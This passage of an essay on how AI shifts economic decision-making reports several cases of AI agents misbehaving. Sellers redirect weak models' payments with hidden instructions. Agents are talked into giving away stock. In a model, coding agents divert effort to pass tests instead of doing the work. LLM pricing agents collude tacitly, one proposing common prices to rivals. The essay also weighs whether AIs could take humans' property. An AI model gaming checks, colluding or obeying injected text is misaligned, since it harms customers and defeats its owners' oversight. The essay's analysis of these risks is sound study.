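Labour rules add to software's advantage, because an employer has to respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for a person but not for software. This difference in labour costs remains even where the use of AI is regulated, as it is in finance. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems as operating in a regulatory vacuum, which is too strong for that sector at least. In *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, 76% of respondents reported that the AI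 Act, the EU's main law on AI, affected them strongly or moderately. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, says in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that firms stay fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology.

The remaining pressure is falling investment in human skill. A bank that expects to automate lending in five years has little reason to train officers who need ten years to become good, and students have little reason to apply. Kulveit and colleagues think this makes the expectation come true sooner, because the machines then compete with fewer skilled people. The loss of skill also lowers E in Aghion and Tirole's formula, since a manager who never learned to judge a loan can't check the software's work, however much time the bank gives her.

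Executives' survey answers suggest that they plan more training. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and other senior leaders, who expected 53% of employees to need more training for their current role between 2026 and 2028, and 29% to need retraining for a different one. Companies may not provide this training, however, because they often cut training first when money is short.

### The advantage of the person on the spot

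Software can also move decisions from one group of people to another, usually from the branch to head office. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it is hard to put into words. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customer always wants peppermint ice cream, but an executive in another state doesn't. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case because it turns local knowledge into data that head office can copy and lets head office process much more data at once.

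Their model can be applied to a chain of two cafés, owned either by their managers or by headquarters. Running the cafés jointly multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager who broke with headquarters and ran her café alone would still get a fraction α of the value her effort has under joint operation. If managers can't pass on their local knowledge, then in the model it is always better for them to own their cafés. An owner gains from learning the neighbourhood's tastes even if she later breaks with the chain, so she puts more effort into learning them.

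Once headquarters can copy that knowledge, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 20%, for example, joint running has to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Headquarters also has to keep up with all the information. For a chain of N cafés, of which headquarters can follow only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

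With 100 cafés and the same α of 20%, λ must be above about 6 if headquarters can follow 20 of them, but only above about 1.2 if AI allows it to follow all 100. The threshold of 6 exaggerates the obstacle, because the model compares owning every café with owning none. A real chain could take over the 20 cafés it can follow and leave the rest to their managers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their best evidence on managers is much older than today's AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central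 managers came to decide which items each store would stock.

The figures on firm size are also consistent with this argument. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. The four largest retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow, with sales rising more than staff numbers.

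This evidence is consistent with the theory but tests it only weakly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves describe private-equity firms buying up opticians and car washes, for which money may matter more than data. A large chain can also leave its branches a lot of freedom, so a concentrated industry is only indirect evidence of centralised decisions.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss what could limit centralisation. People may keep an edge in rare cases with little data, and a trading system that has to react in milliseconds can't wait for a distant headquarters. Laws may require a human in charge, or people may want one, as with judges and pilots. The economists expect the share of the economy covered by these exceptions to shrink if AI keeps improving, though not necessarily steadily.

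IBM's survey seems to contradict them. In it, 79% of executives said they were decentralising decision-making and distributing accountability as AI takes on a larger role. The survey may be biased, since IBM sells AI and consulting, and executives may flatter their own companies. But the two accounts may be compatible. A chain can make each branch manager accountable for results while a central system sets the prices, rotas and orders. The chain then looks more decentralised on paper, even though head office has more real authority.

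### How far delegation has gone

Securities trading is the most automated of these markets, though only some of the algorithms use AI. Business Standard reported that algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of cash trades by value on India's National Stock Exchange by the end of February 2025. Human traders had accounted for most of this value until 2023–24, but in derivatives, algorithms had held the larger share for most of a decade. *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) reports that colocation, in which traders place their servers beside the exchange's own to save fractions of a second, reached a record 43.4% of cash turnover for the financial year so far.

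Many trading algorithms just follow fixed instructions, such as splitting a pension fund's large order into small pieces. A 2023 study by the regulator AFM found that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading, but in April 2026 AFM judged that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread. AI trading systems typically still work within approvals that people design. *AI in Markets* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Financial Markets Standards Board similarly found AI embedded in trading processes but not yet operating autonomously in market-facing roles.

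In ESMA's survey, firms reported 836 uses of AI in the third quarter of 2025, about half of them still in development. They classed 5% of these uses as highly autonomous, with the human "out of the loop". Only ten of the 836 were for algorithmic trading, three for high-frequency trading and two for automated investment advice. Most of the rest were for routine tasks such as drafting, translation and data processing.

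These numbers probably understate how much money machines direct. ESMA counted uses, so a trading system that moves billions counts the same as a chatbot. The sample also leans towards small firms in small markets. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, and 44% were in Portugal or Malta.

The degree of automation in lending varies greatly from firm to firm. Korinek lists credit scoring as advice that a person approves, but Upstart, an American online lending company, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans went from rate request to funding with no human involvement on its side. Upstart was built around automation, and a traditional bank may automate a much smaller share of its loans.

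In hiring, it is harder to tell who decides. Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, faces an American lawsuit alleging age discrimination. A 2025 ruling in the case cited the company's own figure of 1.1 billion applications rejected using its tools. Workday says its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions. That could be formally true, but the figure doesn't show how many of the rejected applications a person read.

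Shoppers mostly still approve their own purchases. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, the shopper had to confirm the order. But an assistant that narrows a thousand coats to three has already made most of the decision. This influence matters because consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

The newest figures on AI's role in running firms are chief executives' own estimates, from an IBM survey. They estimated that AI makes 25% of certain operational decisions today without human intervention, and expected this to reach 48% by 2030. The question covered only decisions for which a firm can write down consistent rules and limits, so the 25% doesn't apply to all business decisions. 64% were comfortable basing major strategic decisions on AI-generated input, though in those cases AI only advises. They also said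 that only a quarter of their workforce used AI regularly.

### Agents that buy, sell and manage

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people filled the fridge.

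The AI found suppliers for unusual requests but ran the shop badly. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts when customers pressed for them. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention the project as an early case of an AI making a firm's key decisions. They call some of its choices comically bad but can imagine a later version doing much better.

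A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models ran the shop with better tools, and weeks of selling at a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. This helped less than one might expect, because the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Procedures such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price worked better. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* who tried a version in their newsroom persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

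In Magentic Marketplace, a simulation Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, AI agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home-repair firms. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search returned exactly the right businesses. They did worse with more realistic searches, and showing them more options often didn't help.

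The agents' most striking failure was their tendency to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. Sellers could also redirect all of the weakest models' payments by hiding instructions in their messages, though Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at manipulation.

Developers have since replaced all these models, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often today's agents make such mistakes. But the first-offer problem would matter even if every customer got a decent meal. If shoppers' agents take the first acceptable offer, a restaurant gains more by spending on faster replies than on better food, and families' spending no longer rewards what they care about. Sellers' agents can also cause problems, for instance when pricing algorithms learn not to undercut each other.

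### Measuring who decides

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Together with labour's share of income, which statistical offices already publish, these measures would show much more clearly how much influence people have left.

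AI's share of output would be hard to calculate even with good data. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, and they include owners' income from AI in capital without listing it separately. When an accountant uses AI to finish twice as many tax returns, there is also no obvious way to split the fees between the accountant's work and the AI's.

For corporate decisions, the closest thing to a measure is IBM's 25%. That figure is an estimate by executives, published by a company that sells AI, and it leaves out the major decisions that Kulveit and colleagues had in mind. ESMA's question about whether a human is in the loop is better, because firms had to answer it for particular systems. If ESMA repeated the survey and weighted each use by the money involved, there would be a proper measure for at least one market.

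Unsupervised spending should be the easiest of these to count. Every payment leaves a record, and banks and card companies could mark those that an agent made without a person's confirmation. But Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) write in *The Agentic Economy* that comparable global data on delegated AI tasks and human override are not yet available, so they use AI investment, adoption, robot numbers and data-centre electricity instead. These are weak evidence of delegation, as Gondauri and Batiashvili more or less acknowledge, because all of them can rise while people still make every important decision.

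Better records of who approved what would still not show the difference between formal and real authority. A lending manager who signs 500 files a day without opening them would appear in the statistics as making 500 human decisions. Approval rates don't show the difference either, because a manager might approve 97% of loans after careful study or after none. Anthropic measured the difference by swapping commands. A bank could similarly slip a few plainly bad applications into its managers' queues each month and count how many they stop.

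## Whether owners and markets can keep AI agents to their instructions

Slipping bad applications into the queue would show a bank how well its managers check, but it wouldn't make checking any cheaper. A manager needs about as long to read a loan file carefully as she did ten years ago, while the software that prepares the file gets cheaper every year. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this gap will limit what the whole economy gets out of AI. Cheaper computing and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people's time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. So AI agents can do more and more work that would cost too much to check.

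They think this explains which AI products caught on first. People can judge a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes take longer to judge, but competition still pushes firms to automate them.

A sensible firm might skip checking an AI agent's work if its customers would bear most of the losses from a fault. Suppose an agent writes an update to payroll software, and a proper check by an engineer costs $2,000. The update has a 1% chance of a serious fault, which would cost the software company $100,000 and its customers $900,000. Even a perfect check would save the company only $1,000 on average, so it releases the update unchecked, although the check would save the company and its customers a combined $10,000 on average. Since the agent can write fifty updates in the time one used to take, the company makes this choice fifty times as often.

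Catalini and colleagues call the cost that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality. In their worst case, measured output rises sharply while a shrinking share of it is what anyone wanted. They also expect fewer capable checkers as firms automate junior jobs. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help. The software company would pay for the check if it owed its customers the full $900,000.

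The alternative is to have AI check AI. The paper warns that this creates false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Anthropic's test with planted commands is evidence in favor of automated checking, which caught far more of the commands than people did. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and testers can plant only the faults they have thought of, so such a test reveals little about the mistakes that two similar models would both miss.

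### An agent with a second goal

When owners can't check everything their AI agents do, market prices might help keep the agents to their instructions. Pinter (2026) examines this possibility with a mathematical model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are his own.

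Each firm in the model has an amount A of AI capacity. Its agent puts part of this into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to something that raises the agent's own score without helping the business. A coding agent might spend its time getting software to pass the tests instead of making it work. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner has formal authority and the agent has real authority.

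The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the score. It therefore diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score:

m(X) × Π_a = ψ / (b0 + b).

On the left, Π_a is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, X is the total capacity that all agents divert, and m(X) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, allowing for the risk of a loss that hits every firm. On the right, ψ is the weight of the score in the agent's objective, and b0 determines how quickly the rewards of diversion shrink. If b0 is 0.1, the reward for diverting a little more has halved by the time the agent diverts 0.1.

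To put numbers in, let A = 1, ψ = 0.1 and b0 = 0.1. Let output be the useful capacity raised to the power γ, with γ = 0.3, so that 1% more useful capacity gives about 0.3% more output. After wages adjust, the condition becomes

m × 0.3 × (1 − b)^(−0.7) = 0.1 / (0.1 + b).

With no risk of a common loss, m is 1 and the agent diverts about 19% of its capacity. Output is only 6% lower than with a fully obedient agent, because the last units of capacity add the least. If m is 0.8, which could mean a 40% chance of losing half of all income, the agent diverts about 24% of its capacity and output is 8% lower than with a fully obedient agent.

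An agent with a second goal doesn't necessarily act on it. In this example with m = 1, if ψ were below 0.03, even the first diverted unit would reduce profit by more than it added to the score, so the agent would divert nothing.

### The restraint from prices

Diversion partly limits itself. As agents divert more capacity, useful capacity becomes scarcer and more valuable. With less useful AI for people to work with, firms also want fewer workers, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity even more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to work.

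In the example, the wage part of this restraint is small. Suppose labour receives 60% of output. If wages stayed where they would be without diversion, the agent would divert about 21% of its capacity. Instead, wages fall by 6% along with output, which reduces the diversion to 19% but leaves workers worse off. The restraint also works only if the agent's objective includes the firm's profit. An agent that pursued only its score wouldn't respond to wages.

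An AI agent can divert less capacity even as AI replaces workers and wages restrain the agent less. In a variant of Pinter's model, AI takes over more tasks and labour's share of income falls from 65% to 55%. Diversion still falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, because useful work by AI has become more rewarding. Owners get a more obedient agent and output rises by about 5%, but wages fall by about 11%. The result assumes that firms don't respond by installing more AI, which could cancel the fall in diversion.

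### How shared risk weakens the restraint

The model assumes that diversion at one firm can hurt others. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The probability of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. If the loss happens, people keep a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq.

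The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. When other agents divert more, the expected return from useful work falls while the reward for a high score stays the same, so each agent diverts more too. With ξ = 2.1 and ρ = 0.5, the worked example settles at the higher of its two figures, 24% diversion. That much diversion creates a 40% chance of losing half of all income, which makes m 0.8, and agents divert 24% when m is 0.8. This feedback would disappear if a loss cut scores in the same proportion as profits.

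Strong feedback can produce two stable outcomes from the same starting conditions. In Pinter's illustration, agents divert about 3% of capacity if they expect others to divert little and about 87% if they expect others to divert a lot, and either expectation proves correct. A third solution, at 35%, is unstable because a small error in expectations leads away from it. By the paper's formula, the chance of a common loss is about 14% at the low level of diversion and 99% at the high level.

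This illustration makes extreme assumptions, since the common loss destroys 99% of output. The paper gives a condition that guarantees a single outcome when the risk is milder, and the worked example with a 50% loss easily meets that condition. The possibility of two outcomes is therefore worth taking seriously mainly if one already expects AI failures to be catastrophic.

### Too much AI, too little, and the limits of checking

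In this model, each owner who buys AI capacity takes wages and the common risk as given. But when all owners buy more, wages rise, which weakens the restraint on agents, and the extra diversion makes a common loss more likely. Firms therefore install too much capacity, unless the feedback is strong enough to reverse this result. In one illustration, they install 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best for people.

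With two industries, the market can also install too little AI capacity. Pinter imagines a final product that combines software and devices. The software agents divert about 61% of their capacity from useful work, and the device agents divert 0.25%. More AI in device-making produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, giving the software agents more reason to do useful work. Adding a unit of capacity in devices reduces total diversion by 0.021 units, while adding one in software increases it by 0.634. A small charge on AI capacity raises people's welfare if it is applied in software and lowers it if applied in devices.

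This reversal depends on the example and disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other. A small charge on both industries raised welfare in all 27 variations in the paper, so a government that couldn't tell the industries apart might still do some good.

More checking doesn't always help either. Firms in the model can reduce diversion by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for faulty work. But when every firm does this, useful output grows and wages rise, so each owner gains less than she expected and the agents have slightly less reason to work. Without common risk, owners would buy a little too much verification. With common risk, checking also protects other firms, so owners could buy too much or too little. Moving a little money from AI capacity into verification does raise welfare, because it reduces diversion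 without reducing useful output.

This seems to contradict the warning that firms will check too little, mostly because the two arguments make different assumptions about who bears the harm. Customers bear nine-tenths of it in the payroll example, but in the version of the model without common risk, a firm's diversion does no direct damage outside the firm, so nobody else needs protecting. The payroll example seems more realistic for software that can damage other people's systems.

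The size of these effects in practice is unknown. To get rough estimates, Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over a year. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that only one outcome is possible. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. Two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

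These are AI systems' opinions about how often AI systems cheat, so they are poor evidence that diversion is low. The paper acknowledges that low diversion is largely an input to the exercise. Measurements of how working agents use their computing time would be far more useful.

### Obedient agents and high prices

The agents in that model do something their owners don't want, but pricing software can harm people while following its instructions exactly. An owner tells it to maximise profit, and buyers rely on competition to keep that instruction harmless, because if one seller charges too much, another can undercut it and take its customers.

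Whether undercutting a rival is profitable depends on how quickly the rival responds. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €500 a day at a high price and €300 at a competitive one. A station that undercuts the other earns €900 a day until the other responds, and then both earn €300 a day for ten days before prices recover. If the response takes a week, the station gains €2,800 and then loses €2,000, so the cut is worth making. If software responds within an hour, the gain is about €17 and the loss is still €2,000. Both stations can work this out without speaking to each other, and both keep the high price.

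Economists call this tacit collusion, and algorithms can learn it by themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learning, a method in which a program tries many actions and keeps a running estimate of how well each one works. The programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and, without being able to communicate, consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it with price cuts of their own, then gradually returned to high prices.

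These programs needed a long and costly training period, which made some economists doubt that firms would use them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from real petrol stations in Germany, where stations must publish their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or quicker responses to competitors. They counted a station as a user if at least two of four such signs changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test.

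Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect prices, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, since headquarters may help pay for new technology. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), reported in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre between the pump price and its costs, the increase would be 1.2 cents.

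The pattern across markets suggests that competition weakened. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. In those markets, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Better demand forecasting alone would not explain this pattern, because it would have helped the lone stations too. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations used the software, and they had no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any company.

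### Pricing by language models

Language models need no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and its own sales, and left notes for itself. The researchers told each agent in everyday language to maximise long-run profit and never mentioned cooperation. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level.

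Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects on prices and profits. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and profits came close to monopoly levels. Another mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents charged substantially more. An owner could easily choose the wording that led to higher prices without meaning to harm customers.

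Later experiments suggest that these high prices are fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied how much the sellers had in common. A patient agent is instructed to value profits over a long period, and an impatient one to value only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
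|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Variety among sellers gives buyers some protection, but it is unreliable. On these results, a town with five different petrol stations is at less risk of high prices than a town with two. But buyers did worse with three sellers than with two, and using models of different sizes hardly helped, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high when firms used different pricing agents.

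How a firm connects the model to its market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for identical goods in which the cheapest seller takes every customer. Agents that set a price each round after seeing their rival's past prices could keep prices high, but agents that updated their pricing only every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price. An inspector who looked only at the model and its instructions could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

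High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by a set amount, and compared how its rival reacted. Of nine language models that received instructions but no training in pricing, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Several of the other models priced high because they misread the market, for instance by focusing on round numbers in the currency.

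Fish and colleagues report that their own results hold with GPT-5.2. The experiments differ in length, and prices were still falling in two of Tran and Yu's sessions when those ended after 100 rounds, so the results don't establish how often GPT-5.2 would overcharge. It still matters to buyers whether agents keep prices high by punishing price cuts or by mistake. A new seller can profitably undercut the others and bring prices down if nobody punishes price cuts, but has much less reason to try if the agents do.

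Training can also teach agents to punish undercutting when nobody intended it. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When two copies of the trained model competed, they kept prices high and made undercutting unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Competing firms that buy the same pricing agent could end up keeping prices high in this way without knowing it.

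Some agents propose price agreements to their rivals. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs, the start-up behind Anthropic's office shop, on a simulated vending business. In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents, which would be price-fixing if human managers did it, and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked."

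Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from simulations like these. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found few studies of agents trading with one another in a live market. It also reports that reading an agent's written reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion, because in one experiment the model whose reasoning most closely matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

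Better checking by owners wouldn't protect buyers from this. An owner who discovers that her coding agent is faking test results has reason to stop it, but a station owner whose pricing software turns out to have raised margins by 40% has good reason to leave it running. Her customers could once have found a lower price at the next station, but if that station uses similar software, they will pay much the same there.

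## Whether owning the machines keeps people in charge

The strongest reply to the concern about human influence is that machines are property. The station owner keeps whatever her pricing software earns, and she can replace it tomorrow. Similarly, if machines take over all the work, their owners will receive the income and can still tell them what to do. Humanity would become something like a landed class living on the rent from a very productive estate.

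Some argue that people will lose influence as workers but that owning capital will make up for it. That works only if enough people own capital, they can direct how it is used, and their claims to it are still honored once they contribute nothing else.

### Why property rights might survive

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that powerful AI systems would have good reason not to take the property of people who can no longer defend it. His example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of it, and would win any civil war that followed. Assadi thinks the law and fellow feeling partly explain why they don't, but that the main reason is that every other owner would fear being next and stop investing. He cites Bolshevik Russia, which seized industry without compensation between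 1918 and 1921, wrecked its economy and backed away from the policy within a few years.

On this view, AIs that owned property and traded with each other would leave human owners alone for the same reason. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a related proposal to give AI systems basic legal rights. In an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi said that Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to want human labour, for instance to maintain data centres, whereas his own argument holds even if people do no work and live off what they own.

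Assadi names two cases in which his argument would fail. A single AI far ahead of everyone else could steal everything, because it would have no other AIs to alarm. AIs that coordinated perfectly could agree to rob only humans. He thinks both are unlikely, partly because he expects AI to join the economy gradually, and gives only a 5–10% chance to an explosion in which AI software rapidly improves itself. Some of his evidence for a gradual transition, such as AI's trouble with booking flights, is already out of date.

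Assadi's history also shows that owners can tolerate theft from outsiders. Andrew Jackson's administration stripped the Cherokees of their land, and Assadi argues that this badly hurt Americans because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. But white Americans went on buying and selling land among themselves. If AIs came to see humans as outsiders, robbing humans might not frighten other AIs much. The argument is a decent reason to doubt that many competing AIs would suddenly seize everything humans own, but it doesn't rule out the human share of the economy shrinking lawfully.

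### Who owns capital now

Only some people would own the machines. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* reports that the top tenth of American households hold about 90% of equities and mutual funds, and the bottom half about 1%. In Tabarrok's first example, AI adds 41 units of income a year, none of it in wages. If American households received those units in proportion to their shareholdings, the top tenth would get about 37 and the bottom half about 0.4.

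Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares of a single index fund, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

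The real figure would probably be higher, because poorer people own little that would gain from automation. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and for the poorest half, real estate makes up about half of what they have. An ordinary house in Kansas City won't earn much from a boom in robots. Stocks should do better, but 42% of Americans had none in 2022, and the Gini coefficient for publicly traded stock is above 0.9.

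Small investors also miss much of the fastest growth, which tends to happen while firms are still private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The essay attributes this mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. Ordinary savers can get some of the benefit through public companies, such as Microsoft, that own stakes in private ones, but founders, early employees and large investors get most of it.

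AI investment advice wouldn't necessarily help poorer savers catch up. If everyone with the same budget can buy equally good advice, nobody gets ahead through a talent for investing, and those who start out richest and save most stay richest. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that a locked-in ruling caste would have less reason to care about everyone else. Owning the machines could therefore keep humans in charge as a group while leaving most people with little influence.

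### Whether owners direct what they own

Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers. Suppose a nurse has $100,000 in an index fund that holds 500 companies, or $200 in each on average. If she worked out how to make one of them 2% more valuable and persuaded its managers to do it, she would gain $4, so reading the annual report isn't worth her time. The fund company votes her shares, but it also has little reason to study each firm closely, since rival funds that hold the same shares would benefit without doing the work.

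In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) gives five arguments against relying on ownership. One is that managers have more legal control than investors, know the business better and care about it more, so investors can do little except prevent the worst abuses. He expects investors to have even less control over AI-run companies, because these companies will move faster than their owners and work in new industries that their owners barely understand. People could then lose practical control long before they lost their shares.

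The best reply is that AI could work for the owners too. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay imagines an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who held a given percentage of the capital also had the complete loyalty of the same percentage of industrialists and workers. Aristocrats in that position would have kept up. An AI adviser could read all 500 annual reports for the nurse at very little cost, notice that a company was wasting her money, and vote accordingly. It could also find other shareholders who agreed with her. This would remove the main reason small shareholders are passive, which is that monitoring companies takes more effort than the returns justify.

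But the commenter assumes that developers have solved alignment and that loyal AI can compete with disloyal AI. Without those assumptions, owners end up like Christiano's investors, whose advisers trick them into thinking they have changed the world. Even a loyal adviser sees only what a company discloses, and the company's managers have their own AI.

The nurse probably knows she wants a comfortable retirement but has no view on how a lithium mine in Chile should expand. On most votes, even a loyal adviser would have to fill in a preference she doesn't have. If three companies supplied most people's advisers, the defaults those companies chose could settle many shareholder votes. She would keep her formal authority, and perhaps be better off, but she wouldn't direct very much.

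Some capital may end up with no living person in charge of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that a growing share of income will go to family trusts and charitable foundations that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but one that spent only this minimum and earned a 30% annual return would still double in size roughly every three years. An AI trustee could manage such a foundation under instructions from someone long dead, and statisticians would still count its assets as human-owned.

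### Whether ownership lasts

Like Duvenaud, Millidge compares human owners to the aristocracy, which held most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

Part of Millidge's explanation is that capital changed form. Landowners held fields, while the high returns were in factories and railways. They could in theory have bought a share of everything, but much of the growth came from new firms. Many of these started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest. He thinks the same is true of start-ups today, and that current index funds will miss much of what AI creates.

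He also argues that owners can't charge for profits they can't predict. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all of a farmer's surplus, but he had no idea what a cotton mill on the same field would earn. If the field was worth £10 a year to a farmer and £100 to a mill owner, the landlord might ask for £15, leaving the mill owner £85 to invest. AI agents that traded on their own account could build up capital in the same way, even if people owned everything at first.

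From this Millidge concludes that owners' share must dwindle unless they capture all of the gains, since a leak of even 1% compounds. That is true eventually, but the size of the leak matters enormously. Suppose people own the whole economy and it doubles ten times. At each doubling, a fraction ℓ of the gains on their capital leaks to newcomers, who keep all the gains on their own. People's final share is

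(1 − ℓ/2)¹⁰.

If 1% of the gains leak, people still own 95% of an economy about a thousand times as large. If half the gains leak, they own less than 6%, although they are 58 times as rich as when they started. Millidge guesses that incumbents have usually kept less than half of the new value, which would put people near the second case. He doesn't measure this, and his conclusion depends heavily on it. He also expects most people to live much better while their share falls.

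One of the replies disputes the history, pointing out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answer that this leaves out the families and rulers who lost everything to conquest, revolution or land reform. A Macmillan history textbook partly supports both views for Britain. Around 1850, most British farmland still belonged to a few thousand families, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century. Individual aristocrats suffered little materially, but as a class they had to make way for businessmen.

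It is less clear why the aristocrats declined. *Social class and the spirit of capitalism* notes that standard theories of wealth inequality can't explain it, because the aristocrats had more money and better education than the people who overtook them. The paper draws on research into how people's circumstances shape their preferences. If aristocrats declined partly because of their tastes, then owners whose AI advisers invest for them needn't decline in the same way, and the analogy is weaker than Millidge suggests.

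A more important difference is that the mill owners were people. The nobility's loss was a gain for other humans, who could put their profits in the bank and leave them to their children. Human ownership as a whole can shrink only if something that isn't human can keep what it earns.

### Companies that AI runs

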